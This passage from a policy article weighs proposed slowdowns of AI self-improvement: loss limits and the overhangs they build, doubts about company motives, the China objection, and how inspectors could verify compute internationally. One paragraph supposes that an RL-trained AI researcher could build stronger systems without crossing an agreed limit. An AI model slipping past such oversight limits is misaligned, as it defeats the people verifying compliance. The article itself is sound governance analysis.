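Even an honest company would keep learning while it waited. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could spend the time finding better ways to train. When the limit rises, or someone breaks it, they could use all the saved-up improvements at once. Policy researchers call this an overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that other limits on pace create one too.

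| What the agreement limits | What inspectors must check | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The test, the training code and the data | Better training methods that nobody has used yet |
| The share of compute spent on research | What the chips are doing | Chips that a company can switch back to research |
| How soon a new model may do AI research | When its weights last changed and what it works on | More capable models waiting to start |

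A slowdown can still be useful even if it creates an overhang. If safety researchers gain a year now and lose four months to faster progress later, they still have eight extra months. But the end of the slowdown could be more dangerous than the beginning, particularly if a company can steal or buy methods that its rivals discovered but didn't use.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, though worse than some alternatives, and that adding a limit on new pretraining methods would improve it. They think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable systems without crossing the limit. They support the proposal provided a reasonable third party decides who has complied. Pachocki doesn't say in his essay who that would be.

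### Whom a slowdown would help

Critics had attacked the companies' motives since June. According to Outlook Business, Sacks wrote after Anthropic's first call that the company had warned that self-improvement could end humanity and then raced ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, thought Anthropic was promoting an option it didn't plan to take because it expected to sell shares to the public. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more favorable and said the idea seemed less far-fetched than it would have until recently.

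Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a different test of sincerity in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. Under his test, the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, but the company in second place could use the best model to build a better one. Still, his rule would make it hard for anyone to stay ahead, and it is a fair challenge to a company that warns about self-improvement while using its own top model for research.

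The charge of regulatory capture has some basis. Evaluators and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a permanent ceiling on capability would let the current leaders keep their customers and data centers without facing a technically superior challenger. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

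But a temporary ceiling would hurt the leaders most, because they would reach it first and have to wait while their competitors caught up. OpenAI's loss figures also helped its rivals, and an ordinary attempt to block competition would hardly begin that way. The details of a rule matter more than its supporters' motives. A limit that applies only near the frontier and ends when monitoring reaches a stated milestone is poorly suited to keeping newcomers out, but one without an end date could do so very effectively.

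The other main objection is that slowing down helps China. Amodei accepts a version of this objection, writing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Companies that slow down alone can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind, whatever pace they choose. Suppose American companies are four months ahead and cut their pace in half while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eight months. By then the Americans have done four months of work, so they have delayed by four months. If they had slowed down by only a quarter, the lead would have lasted 16 months, but the total delay would still have been four.

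The American lead over Chinese developers in released models has been roughly two to ten months in recent years, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Companies in democracies probably can't gain that much time on their own. They might gain somewhat longer than that lead if the American lead in unreleased models is larger, or if Chinese developers depend on copying American models and would have less to copy when American companies slow down. Otherwise, Amodei needs the third step of his plan as well as the second.

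### Agreements between countries

The Toda Peace Institute, which studies international conflict, agrees with Amodei about the size of the danger but thinks a coalition of democracies is too narrow. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. An international body would eventually be able to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Countries especially exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting standards for tests and reports.

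Such a body would have more legitimacy than six companies and the American president. It might also be slow, and a major power could refuse to let it in. The institute suggests learning from arms control, where inspectors have worked between governments that deeply distrusted each other.

Wider plans, including *AI 2040: Plan A* and the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention, also need a way to give each government convincing evidence about computers in another country. Anthropic can give METR's staff desks and passwords because it believes they won't pass what they see to OpenAI. China would have much less reason to trust an American inspector with the same access, and the United States would not want a Chinese inspector in Anthropic's offices.

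Inspectors could learn some things without that access. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and governments can partly trace the supply of advanced chips. But inspectors couldn't tell from the number of chips whether those chips were training a model, running automated researchers or answering customers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown.

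An international agreement therefore has to trade ease of inspection against effectiveness. Governments could check a limit on new data centers fairly easily from outside, and it would slow an intelligence explosion that needed more hardware, but it would do much less against one driven by software improvements on existing chips. To stop that kind, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, so they would need to enter the data centers or attach monitoring devices that both governments trust not to leak secrets.
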